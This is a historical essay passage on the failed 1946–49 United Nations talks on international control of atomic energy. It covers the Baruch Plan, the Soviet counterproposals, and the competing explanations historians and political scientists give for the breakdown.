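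The scientists probably could not have stopped the changes. When they fought the May–Johnson Bill, they had a published text, congressional hearings and senators who wanted the bill to fail. Baruch's proposal was secret until he read it out, Congress did not vote on it, and the senators who cared most about it were more suspicious of the Soviets than he was. Truman had chosen Baruch for his standing with those senators and was unlikely to risk losing him because physicists objected.

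The consultants were in a better position than the Federation because they knew in May what Baruch intended. They had refused to work for him so that they would remain free to object, but they rarely objected in public. If Oppenheimer and Lilienthal had announced before June 14 that the veto clause would wreck their plan, they might have persuaded Truman to let Baruch postpone the veto question. But Baruch might also have resigned and turned the Senate against any plan. The report's publication in March affected him more than anything the scientists did afterwards, because everyone could compare his proposal with it, and he had to build on a plan he had not written.

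## The negotiations at the United Nations

Baruch addressed delegations from twelve countries on June 14, 1946: the five permanent members of the Security Council, plus Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. Most soon supported his proposal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on June 19 with a counterproposal that put the same steps in nearly the opposite order.

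### Gromyko's proposal

Gromyko wanted to begin with a treaty under which countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. The UN library lists the three-page text as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946).

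A second resolution, on control, would have set up two committees, one to arrange exchanges of scientific information and the other to study how to ensure that countries obeyed the ban. This left inspection for later discussion, and nothing in the treaty depended on the outcome. Gromyko also rejected any limit on the veto.

Wu quotes the political scientist Joseph Nogee, who thought the Soviet proposal was "no plan at all," only a few principles and a suggestion for organizing further talks. Gromyko argued that a ban would make a good impression on peace-loving countries and improve relations between them. According to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, a newspaper report, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens answered by listing broken agreements to outlaw weapons, including one against poisoning wells.

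Gromyko later complained that people had misunderstood his position on punishing violators. On July 31 he told the UNAEC's control committee that he also expected the Security Council to act against them, with sanctions if necessary, as Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. But because he had kept the veto, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had to fear sanctions.

### The two plans, step by step

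Baruch never published a timetable. The Atomic Archive describes his plan as reducing the American arsenal by "carefully defined stages," but Wu finds that neither Baruch's speech nor the three memoranda his delegation submitted in July defined those stages. The order given below for the American plan combines the speech with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the negotiators might have changed it.

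| Plan and step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each would hold if the deal then broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: talks | Scientific information needed to judge the plan | Nothing | The United States has its bombs, plants and methods; the Soviet Union may have saved up to a year |
| American plan: the ADA surveys and controls ore | Most of its remaining scientific secrets; control of its ore | Control of its ore and secrecy about how much it has | The United States has its bombs and plants and knows where Soviet uranium is; the Soviet Union can take back its mines |
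| American plan: the ADA takes over plants | Its plants and industrial methods | Any plants of its own and its secret bomb program | The United States may still have bombs, and most of the plants are on its soil |
| American plan: control is working and penalties exist | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to build them | Nothing more | Nobody has bombs; each can seize the plants on its soil |
| Soviet plan: the treaty takes effect | The right to make or use bombs | The same right | The United States has its bombs, plants and methods |
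| Soviet plan: three months later | Its bombs | Nothing, since it has none | The United States has its plants and methods; the Soviet Union has its secret program |
| Soviet plan: a control agreement, if one follows | Whatever the agreement requires | Whatever the agreement requires | Depends on the agreement |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have taken its main risk early, when the foreign geologists arrived. If the United States then decided that control was not working well enough, it could keep its arsenal, but the Soviet Union could not take back the secrets it had revealed. The United States would have taken its largest risk at the end, after years of watching how the Soviets behaved.

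Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed first, with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Bush had raised a related objection on Acheson's committee that winter. He pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied mainly on the bomb for military power, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, he argued, the Soviets would be stronger.

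Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up less than it seemed to. It did not require them to close Oak Ridge or Hanford, and the draft did not settle what would happen to the uranium and plutonium inside the bombs. If the Americans had stored that material, their engineers could probably have rebuilt the weapons within months. The Soviets would also have had no way to check that the Americans had destroyed the bombs. It is strange that such a suspicious government would offer to rely on an American promise. The most likely explanation is that Gromyko's superiors cared more about branding the bomb as an illegal weapon than about verifying its destruction.

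### How many bombs there were

When the delegates met in 1946, Summerscales writes, "only a handful of warheads" existed. American stockpile figures declassified decades later show nine in the middle of that year, and other estimates range from about six to eleven. The estimates differ partly because they refer to different dates and partly because the Army had no bombs ready to drop. It stored them as parts, and a count of plutonium cores could differ from a count of complete sets of parts.

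The American stockpile held only nine bombs, which weakens the claims both sides made about it. Nine bombs could have destroyed several cities, but they would not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. Scrapping the bombs would have been a smaller sacrifice than Americans imagined, because the country's real advantage was its ability to make more. The government kept the figure secret, so neither voters nor most officials could take it into account.

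The United States used two bombs, a large share of its stock, in the tests at Bikini in July. According to a press clipping in the UC San Diego Library, the Army and Navy had announced them as tests against naval vessels. Planning began before the UNAEC existed, but Truman postponed the tests from May so that members of Congress could attend. As a result, the first explosion came less than two weeks after Gromyko spoke. The second, on July 25, went off underwater and covered the surviving ships with radioactive spray.

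Observers from the countries on the UNAEC, including the Soviet Union, watched the tests from ships nearby. Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, commented that the first test had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. This was propaganda, but the complaint had some basis, since the United States was asking other countries to renounce the bomb while testing its effects on ships. An American could answer that Baruch had never offered to stop work on the bomb before controls existed. The Soviets had made their proposal before the first test, and the tests did not change either government's position.

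### Henry Wallace and the two cards

The most prominent American to make the Soviet case was Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who had been vice president under Roosevelt. After a cabinet discussion in July, Truman asked him for his views. In a letter of July 23, later excerpted in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked the president to consider how American actions looked from abroad. He thought the Bikini tests, the continued production of bombs, new long-range bombers and air bases around half the globe made it look as though the Americans were giving only "lip service to peace."

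Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had progressed or how much uranium it had. The United States held far better cards but wanted to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Wallace wanted a treaty with a "definite sequence of events" instead. He also thought the veto question was irrelevant and that Baruch should never have raised it, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*.

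Baruch's early survey of raw materials confirmed his view about the uranium, and he was probably also right about the value of secrecy to the Soviets. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam's view that Stalin's government considered Western ignorance of the country's real condition one of its greatest diplomatic assets, because the West could not see how weak the war had left the Soviet Union. For such a government, letting foreign geologists survey the country was a serious concession even before anyone found uranium.

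Truman sent Wallace's letter to Byrnes and did little else about it. In a private note that the Truman Library has published, he wrote that the letter was twelve single-spaced pages long and covered everything "from Genesis to Revelations," and that Wallace had been making a record for himself. The Commerce Department released the letter in September, when it seemed about to leak. Wallace had just attacked the administration's Soviet policy in a speech, and on September 20 Truman demanded his resignation.

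Baruch wanted a retraction. The two men met a week later. Baruch's staff and one of Wallace's representatives then drafted a statement admitting errors, but Wallace refused to sign it. Baruch released it anyway on October 2, with a memorandum to Truman on the points in the letter. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* (1946) reported Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted being wrong because he was not fully informed. According to an editors' note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace denied misreading the plan and blamed the impasse on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude.

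Baruch had the stronger argument on one point. Wallace had written as if the Americans meant to decide for themselves when each stage was over, but the delegation's first memorandum, of July 2, stated that the treaty itself would fix the order and timing of the stages and the date on which atomic weapons became illegal. Baruch had therefore already promised in principle what Wallace was asking for. Wallace's complaint still had force, because the Americans had not proposed any dates or tests of success, and a Soviet official could not have learned from the memorandum when the United States would give up its bombs.

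Baruch defended the American refusal to disarm first in a speech that October at Freedom House, an American organization that promoted democracy. He asked why America alone should make sacrifices by disarming "in the cause of good will." Truman had been blunter in a July letter to Baruch, writing that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world could not arm against them.

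### What the scientific committee found

By late July the talks had stalled. Gromyko had told the control committee, known as Committee Two, that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts." He considered inspection incompatible with national sovereignty and thought cooperation among countries was the only real basis for control. The delegates had asked their Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible, and they decided to wait for its answer.

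The committee's discussions were the closest the negotiations came to what the atomic scientists had hoped for, with experts from both sides discussing facts. The committee considered only the technical requirements of control and declined to judge whether governments would accept them. Its members relied mostly on the Smyth report and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, because the Americans had published far more than anyone else. The Soviet member complained that this information was "limited and incomplete", so any conclusion drawn from it was hypothetical.

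In a report that went to Committee Two on October 2, the same day as Baruch's press conference, the committee found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was "not technologically feasible." It also confirmed that peaceful and military work overlapped, and identified the points, from mine to reactor, where somebody might divert material.

The committee used the double negative deliberately. It had found no scientific obstacle to control, which is a weaker claim than having found a method that would work, and it recommended no method. The scientists could agree because they did not address whether control should rely on international ownership, resident inspectors or occasional visits, the question that divided their governments. The American movement had said since 1945 that world control was possible, and an official body with a Soviet member had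 now endorsed a cautious version of this claim. Committee Two used the findings to draft safeguards for each kind of plant, but the Soviet position on ownership and inspection did not change.

In a more discouraging private conversation that month, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his country was not interested in the American plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that even an American offer to stop making bombs would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. The Department of Energy calls this one of the few private exchanges on record. However, the account is Lindsay's own, and Sobolev was not speaking for publication or making an offer, so it is good evidence of the mood but weaker evidence of what Moscow would have refused.

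### Molotov's speech and the December vote

On October 29, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as an attempt to keep a monopoly. He warned that other countries might turn out to have atomic bombs and "something else." He proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as its first aim. This put the Americans on the defensive, since nobody wanted to speak against disarmament. The Assembly passed a resolution on arms reduction on December 14 and asked the UNAEC to report promptly.

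During the same session Molotov conceded that no country should be able to veto the daily work of a control agency. This would have let inspectors act on a majority vote, and it removed one of the strongest American objections to the Soviet position. The Soviet Union still insisted on a veto over Security Council decisions on punishment.

Baruch did not explore the concession. On December 5 he introduced a resolution containing his plan's main principles and pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would give up their seats. Gromyko asked for more time, and on December 17 he stopped taking part in the discussion. Two days later he telegraphed Moscow the text of a finding that a ban on atomic weapons would work only as part of a wider treaty on control (Wilson Center 1946, in translation). The Soviet government therefore had this objection to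 its own plan in writing before the vote.

The commission met at Lake Success, New York, on December 30. Kihss (1946) described the meeting in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* for the New York Herald Tribune. Gromyko spoke first and, unusually, in English. He repeated his objection to the veto clause, agreed that inspectors could decide matters by majority, and asked the delegates to go through Baruch's proposals item by item. Baruch moved that they adopt the report. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto, to show how much the members agreed on, but did not insist. After lunch, ten countries voted to adopt the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

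The report kept most of Baruch's plan, including the rule that no country could veto punishment for violations. It put the ban on atomic weapons and the controls in a single treaty, let inspectors travel freely in every member country, and left the UNAEC to decide when each stage was complete. Like Baruch, the majority did not require the agency to own the mines.

The UNAEC voted on December 30, and its chairman sent the report to the Security Council by letter the next day, according to the agenda of a later Security Council meeting. This probably explains why accounts often get the vote's date or place wrong. The Department of Energy and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, date it December 31, and some accounts place it in the Security Council. The place matters because the UNAEC could only make recommendations, so a Soviet vote against the report there would not have been a veto,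 and the ten votes in favor did not create an agency.

Soviet objections went beyond the veto. Gromyko had rejected every part of the plan in July, and within months of the vote that Baruch forced, he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable." Baruch's tactics had made the veto look like the only major disagreement left, and Kihss described it that way. The vote gave Baruch a public victory, but he lost a chance to find out whether Molotov's concession could lead to others. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman praised the result as "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal." Baruch left with his whole team on January 4, 1947.

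### The Soviet proposals of 1947 and the end of the talks

The Security Council debated the report until March and sent the subject back to the UNAEC. The Soviets proposed twelve amendments, one of which led to an argument about what it meant to destroy a bomb. In the report, "disposal" meant that engineers would take the bombs apart and use the uranium and plutonium as reactor fuel. The Soviet amendment called for destruction and did not mention the fuel, though the Soviets agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed. The American delegate thought the fuel was the real danger and wanted to discuss who would control it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction, and the group could not agree on a definition of "destruction."

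On June 11, 1947, the Soviet Union described the controls it would accept. Countries would keep their own mines and plants, but an international commission would inspect them periodically and check their accounts, and could carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. This went well beyond Gromyko's proposal a year earlier for a committee to study the matter.

The majority considered the proposals much too weak. The Soviets would not allow inspectors to live at the plants, so a government could divert plutonium between visits. American officials said that the inspectors would mostly do bookkeeping. The majority also complained that the Soviets had almost ignored secret plants. Inspectors would have the right to investigate suspicions, but this was of little use if they could not travel around looking for suspicious activity. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had raised the same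 objections to inspecting national plants. The Soviet proposals resembled the system that the International Atomic Energy Agency later ran in many countries, but in 1947 they would have applied to two rivals, one of which already had the bomb.

The majority continued to work out its own plan. In September 1947 it issued a second report, which tried to answer Soviet fears about foreign owners and inspectors:

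- The agency would hold materials and plants in trust for all the member countries.
- The treaty, not the agency, would set the balance of plants and stocks among countries.
- Inspectors would need a warrant or special consent for some searches.

These were sensible answers to objections the consultants had left open, but they did not affect the central objection. The Soviet Union voted against the report, and Poland abstained. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan, did not take it up.

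Some of the American scientists and officials who had worked on the plan had already suggested withdrawing from the talks, but allied governments persuaded them not to. Wu quotes a historian's explanation that the negotiations continued "because world opinion would not let them stop." In May 1948, the UNAEC reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving its three reports. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, accused the Americans of trying to wreck the Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons.

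That autumn the Soviets proposed that the ban and the control agreement be separate treaties that would take effect at the same time. The proposal dropped Gromyko's original demand that the Americans disarm before anyone discussed inspection, but the Soviets still would not accept international ownership or unrestricted access. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and told the UNAEC to keep trying. By then, according to declassified figures, the United States had about fifty bombs. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

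## Why international control failed

Some historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. Others blame American terms that no Soviet government could have accepted, or argue that both sides were negotiating for show. Political scientists have described a problem with inspection that could prevent agreement even between two sincere governments. Some critics blame party politics and secrecy in Washington, which left decisions to people who knew little about the bomb. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on whether a better offer could have succeeded.

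### What Stalin had already ordered

The historian David Holloway points out in *Sources for Stalin and the Bomb* that Western authors wrote a great deal about Soviet nuclear policy during the Cold War but had little evidence to work with. He told the Nuclear Museum that he had become dissatisfied with relying on official statements, opaque military writings and information from the American government. Soviet sources began to open up in the late 1980s, and he used them for his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

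The best evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan is an edict he signed on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. In it, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, to supervise everything from uranium surveys to "the development and production of an atomic bomb." No other organization could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. The last point put Beria in charge of organizing foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. According to a Wilson Center history, the Special Committee answered directly to Stalin and lasted until June 1953.

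Stalin gave this order six weeks before Truman asked Congress for international arrangements and ten months before Baruch spoke, so the American terms cannot have caused it. The negotiations did not slow the work either. On June 21, 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed a treaty against making atomic weapons, the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) set deadlines for a new bomb design bureau. Stalin signed the resolution, in which the ministers ordered two versions of the bomb and called them "jet engines." The plutonium version was due for a ground test by January 1, 1948, but was about twenty months late. The uranium version was due five months after the plutonium deadline.

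These orders show that Stalin would not wait to see what the talks produced. They do not prove that he would have rejected every agreement, since a government can build a weapon while it negotiates to abolish it, as the United States was doing.

Espionage also reduced the value of the American offer. Its early stages promised scientific information, and Stalin was already getting much of that from spies and American publications. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of Smyth's official account in Russian. Groves had supported its publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limits of what people could reveal, and he wrongly believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The first edition mentioned that a by-product of fission had unexpectedly "poisoned" the piles at Hanford by absorbing neutrons. Groves had the passage removed from the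 second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the removal.

Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Stalin would have agreed to any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race, because he thought he could catch up with the American program or compensate in other ways, such as with larger armies. He opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union and saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans.

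Gromyko came to the same conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb," and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's opinion deserves weight because he had known Stalin and conducted the talks. But he was judging in old age what Stalin would have done, and he did not claim that Stalin had told him so.

Some newer evidence is harder to reconcile with this account. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a 2020 Wilson Center essay that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Holloway, introduced cables between Stalin and Molotov that the historian Sergey Radchenko had obtained from Stalin's personal files. On November 7, 1946, Molotov reported from New York that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He asked to add a call for permanent control and special inspection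 bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the addition two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of general arms reductions, because the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

The idea had come partly from Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, who wrote to Molotov and Beria on October 12 that the Soviet "passive defense" made the country seem opposed to all verification. So Stalin did not reject inspection on principle, although Gromyko's speech in July had suggested that he did. But both Skobeltsyn and Molotov argued that the Soviet Union was losing the debate, not that inspection would make it safer. Agreeing to "inspection" also committed Stalin to nothing until somebody named the plants that inspectors could enter. The Wilson Center essay concludes that Stalin and Molotov's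 close attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Stalin was committed to building a bomb but was not close to having one when he opposed the plan. The first Soviet experimental reactor began running only on December 25, 1946, five days before the UNAEC voted, and the first Soviet bomb test was more than two and a half years away. He still had a good deal to bargain with if he had wanted to. Some accounts confuse his commitment with being near success, including the Carnegie Endowment (2005), which describes him as close to achieving his own bomb.

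### The American terms

Even a more trusting leader than Stalin might have refused Baruch's plan, because its stages required the Soviet Union to open itself to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. Soviet officials also doubted that the new authority would be international in practice. Skobeltsyn, who wanted his government to be more active in the talks, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably" American. This was a fair prediction, given how the United Nations usually voted.

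It is hard to know whether better terms would have changed the result, because the Americans never offered them. The Soviets' main demand was early disarmament, which almost no American official would consider. The exceptions were Stimson, with his proposal of September 1945, and Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, who had wanted to renounce atomic weapons altogether. Wallace asked only for a fixed timetable. All three had left the government by the time Molotov was asking Stalin about inspection.

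The officials who remained had several reasons to keep the bomb, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The army had shrunk too far to defend western Europe without it. Many officials believed that even a short monopoly gave the United States diplomatic leverage, and some called the bomb "the winning weapon." Most also looked only about ten years ahead and were sure the country could win an arms race in that time. Baruch's wish for safety was therefore ordinary in Washington. A different negotiator might have dropped the clause on the veto, but he could not have offered to have the United States disarm first without losing the Senate's support.

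The Soviet reaction to the rest of the plan is the main evidence against blaming the American terms. If the stages had been the obstacle, Gromyko could have accepted an international authority in principle and bargained for an earlier date for destroying the bombs. He did not, and his government was still rejecting international ownership two years later. When delegations discussed giving each country a production quota for atomic energy, the Soviet government drafted a directive in November 1948 telling its diplomats that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse, which he could state in public and which many people found persuasive, but they do not show what he would have accepted.

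### Whether either government wanted an agreement

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argued in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that neither government was serious about international control. Bischof's review of the book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), quotes their view that the Baruch Plan was "never meant to be a serious proposal" that the Soviets might accept. In their account, Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, one of his more moderate diplomats, and agreed to negotiate through the United Nations to keep up a "semblance of cooperation," since he could always stop the process there with the veto. By the autumn of 1946, each delegation was mainly trying to make the other take the blame. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) also criticizes the American side, treating its policy as a quest for atomic supremacy.

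Both governments were behaving this way by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. The talks had raised public expectations, so Baruch and others wanted to be sure that voters would blame the Soviets for a failure. Baruch forced the December vote instead of exploring Molotov's concession. Molotov had asked for an inspection clause because American criticism was hurting him.

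Craig and Radchenko's argument is less convincing for the previous winter. Acheson's committee and its consultants developed their system in private, in far more technical detail than a propaganda victory required. People who wanted only propaganda would also not have proposed building plants like those at Oak Ridge in other countries, since that was bound to be unpopular at home.

Truman's motives are also in dispute. Craig and Radchenko see his appointment of Baruch as a way of leading international control to a dead end. A more recent biography, Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), describes a president who "plainly detested" the bomb and at first believed that neither an arms race nor a cold war was inevitable. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps, many of which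 he made under anti-communist pressure at home. Wellerstein's view fits the other evidence better, since Truman needed someone the Senate would trust and soon regretted his choice. But Truman's letters from that summer suggest that he refused to be the first to give up the bomb, even though he detested it. Wellerstein's account clears him of cynicism but doesn't show that he would have offered much more.

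### How inspection could make a country less safe

Even if both governments had wanted an agreement, each would have needed to check that the other was keeping it, and inspectors who could do that might also have learned how to attack the country they were inspecting. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) analyzes this problem in general form. The paper starts from the puzzle that two rivals seldom agree to the balance of power that an arms race would give them anyway, even though doing so would save them money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a government can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

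Coe and Vaynman model two countries, one that may arm in secret and one that watches it. They first consider an agreement without inspectors, in which the second country relies on spies and other outside sources. In slightly simplified notation, such an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The symbols have these meanings:

- **λ** is the chance that secret work produces new weapons in a given period.
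- **τ** is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is what the agreement saves the two countries by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that one can offer the other for complying.
- **G** is what the cheater gains by getting the weapons, compared with what it would have if caught.
- **k** is the cost of the secret work.
- **δ** is a number slightly below 1, because future benefits count for less than present ones.

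The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If we use invented numbers, with S at 10, G at 40, k at 1, λ at 10 percent and δ so close to 1 that it can be ignored, the right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 9τ. The agreement holds if spies would detect the secret work at least 22 percent of the time. If they would detect it only 5 percent of the time, a cheater can expect to gain more than it loses, and the countries need inspectors.

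Inspectors make cheating more likely to be detected, but they also learn things unrelated to cheating, such as where air defenses are weak. If that information makes an attack more attractive, the inspecting country gains less from keeping the peace. It then has less to offer in return for compliance, and at some point it does better by breaking the agreement. No level of inspection will satisfy both sides if any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much.

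Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because battleships were too large to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspection, which Britain resisted because it would have exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces although he had no weapons there to hide. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams.

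Zaidi and Dafoe do not take the Baruch Plan as one of their main cases, but they apply the argument to 1946 and think the problem was severe. Some evidence about American war planning supports them. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. But military planners had great trouble choosing targets because they knew so little about where Soviet sites were. The United States had only thirteen bombs at the end of 1947, so each one had to hit. Foreign geologists and inspectors would have supplied much of the missing information about locations.

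Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that inspection would reveal the locations of their plants while the United States had the only atomic bombs. This danger also explains why the two sides could not agree on the order of the stages. Revealing the locations would have been less dangerous if the Americans had scrapped their bombs first, but the Americans would not do so until inspectors had seen the plants.

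Later negotiators found a way around the problem in one case. In the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the idea of "anytime, anywhere" inspections and agreed to intrusive but limited ones. The Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Diplomats in 1946 probably could not have copied this approach. They had no satellites and did not know where the Soviet plants were, so watching a few agreed sites would not have reassured anyone worried about secret ones.

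Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the quarrel over inspection better than it explains Stalin's motives. They assume that an agreement could give each side roughly what it would get from arming, at less cost. But Stalin wanted to change the balance of power that Hiroshima had created, and a treaty under which nobody had the bomb would still have left the United States with the people who knew how to build one. In their model's terms, he stood to gain so much from the bomb that only very thorough inspection could have deterred him from cheating, and that kind of inspection was the most dangerous for him to allow.

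Craig and Radchenko make a broader structural argument. According to Skorobogatov's summary in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, the United States and the Soviet Union would both have had to submit to a body that could take their bombs, monitor their work and intervene in their internal affairs, and Craig and Radchenko saw little or no chance of this. Unlike the argument about inspection, this one applies equally to the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve.

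### Politics and ignorance in Washington

American decisions might have been better with less secrecy. Groves expected the American monopoly to last for decades, and secrecy kept people who could have corrected him from doing so. A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians could never deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. In 1948 Groves was still describing the comparison between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation" in the *Saturday Evening Post*.

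The armed forces were not much better informed. In November 1946, Berlin newspapers reported that the Soviets had begun copying the B-29, the American bomber that had carried the atomic bombs to Japan. The Army Air Forces dismissed the reports, but the following year three of the copies flew over an air show near Moscow. According to Galen Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes such failures to a lack of central authority. Groves had run all wartime intelligence on the German bomb project himself, and it worked very well, but nobody had the same authority over intelligence on the Soviet project.

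An official who believed the American monopoly would last twenty years had little reason to make a painful concession in 1946. Party politics also made concessions harder. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that because Congress was debating domestic control at the same time, conservatives who sided with the military on that question tended to side with it on international control too. The spy scandal in Canada then made it politically dangerous for Truman to talk of sharing anything with the Soviets. Craig and Radchenko suspect that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, leaked the story to stop international control. Nobody has proved this, and Groves is also a suspect. The story broke a month before the consultants finished their report, so the leak was not a response to their plan.

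Better information would not necessarily have produced a better American offer. Bush and Conant knew as much as anyone and had expected a short monopoly since 1944, yet Bush still wanted the United States to keep its bombs until the last stage of international control. Some people who expected rapid Soviet progress became more interested in attacking the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of such progress could even have prompted a war. American ignorance also cannot explain decisions made in Moscow, where Stalin was remarkably well informed.

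### What might have happened otherwise

Historians have no way to rerun 1946, but they can ask which changes would have affected the reasons each side had for refusing.

Bohr wanted the Western Allies to approach Moscow about the bomb in 1944, before Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union already had a small atomic program. In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* had ordered Soviet scientists to resume research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. But Craig and Radchenko quote Stalin as calling the bomb "problem No. 1" only after Hiroshima. An offer in 1944 would have reached him before he had committed huge resources to the project, and before the Americans had shown what the weapon could do. It might also have reduced mistrust on both sides, since Stalin knew from his spies that his allies were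 hiding something.

This is the best argument for Bohr's proposal, but it is weak evidence that Stalin would have agreed. Bohr had hoped that Soviet scientists would help to build trust, but they had little freedom to do so. Peter Kapitza, the friend who had invited Bohr to Moscow, was one of the nine members of Beria's Special Committee. The Soviet government treated Bohr's call for openness between scientists as a chance to spy, and in November 1945 its intelligence service sent a physicist to Copenhagen to question him about the bomb. Beria's report to Stalin on the visit was published in the same bulletin as Holloway's note on his sources. Bohr appears to have told the physicist little beyond what the Americans had already published.

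Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project may have been unlikely to work, but it was one of the least risky options that were never tried, because Stalin already knew about the project.

According to OSTI, the consultants left out punishments on purpose because they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Offering their report without Baruch's changes would have removed the quarrel over the veto and the Soviets' easiest public argument. It would not have removed international ownership, the survey of Soviet ore or the American bombs. Gromyko objected to ownership and the survey for years, and to the bombs from the start. The Senate might also have rejected a treaty without penalties. The plan would most likely have failed anyway, but everyone would have known sooner that the veto was not the main obstacle.

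Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States." In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, summarized by the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues more generally that changes of leadership and other political upheavals can make arms control possible because they make rivals less certain about each other.

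The events after Stalin's death in March 1953 only partly support Zubok's argument. Stalin's successors soon helped to end the Korean War and became easier to negotiate with, but they kept building bombs and tested a thermonuclear one that August. Soviet leaders did not accept intrusive inspection until the 1980s. According to Coe and Vaynman, they decided then that their generals were resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspection would barely affect the balance of power. By then each side had thousands of warheads, and no inspector could have found enough of them to make a surprise attack safe, whereas a new Soviet leader in 1946 would have had no bombs when facing inspection.

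Zaidi and Dafoe list other changes that might have been enough to secure international control. The United States and the Soviet Union could have been equals in both atomic and conventional weapons, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. They could have had fewer disputes in Europe and Asia, or leaders who cared far more about dangers decades away. An American attack could also have destroyed the Soviet program. Neither a federation of scientists nor a better negotiator could have brought about any of these changes.

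### Whether the failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined," meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. This is convincing for the plans that governments actually discussed. Stalin's commitment to his own bomb was probably enough by itself. The American refusal to disarm until control was working was probably enough too, since the Soviets never accepted an agreement on those terms. Baruch's veto clause and Groves's bad forecasts made matters worse, but removing them would have left both obstacles in place.

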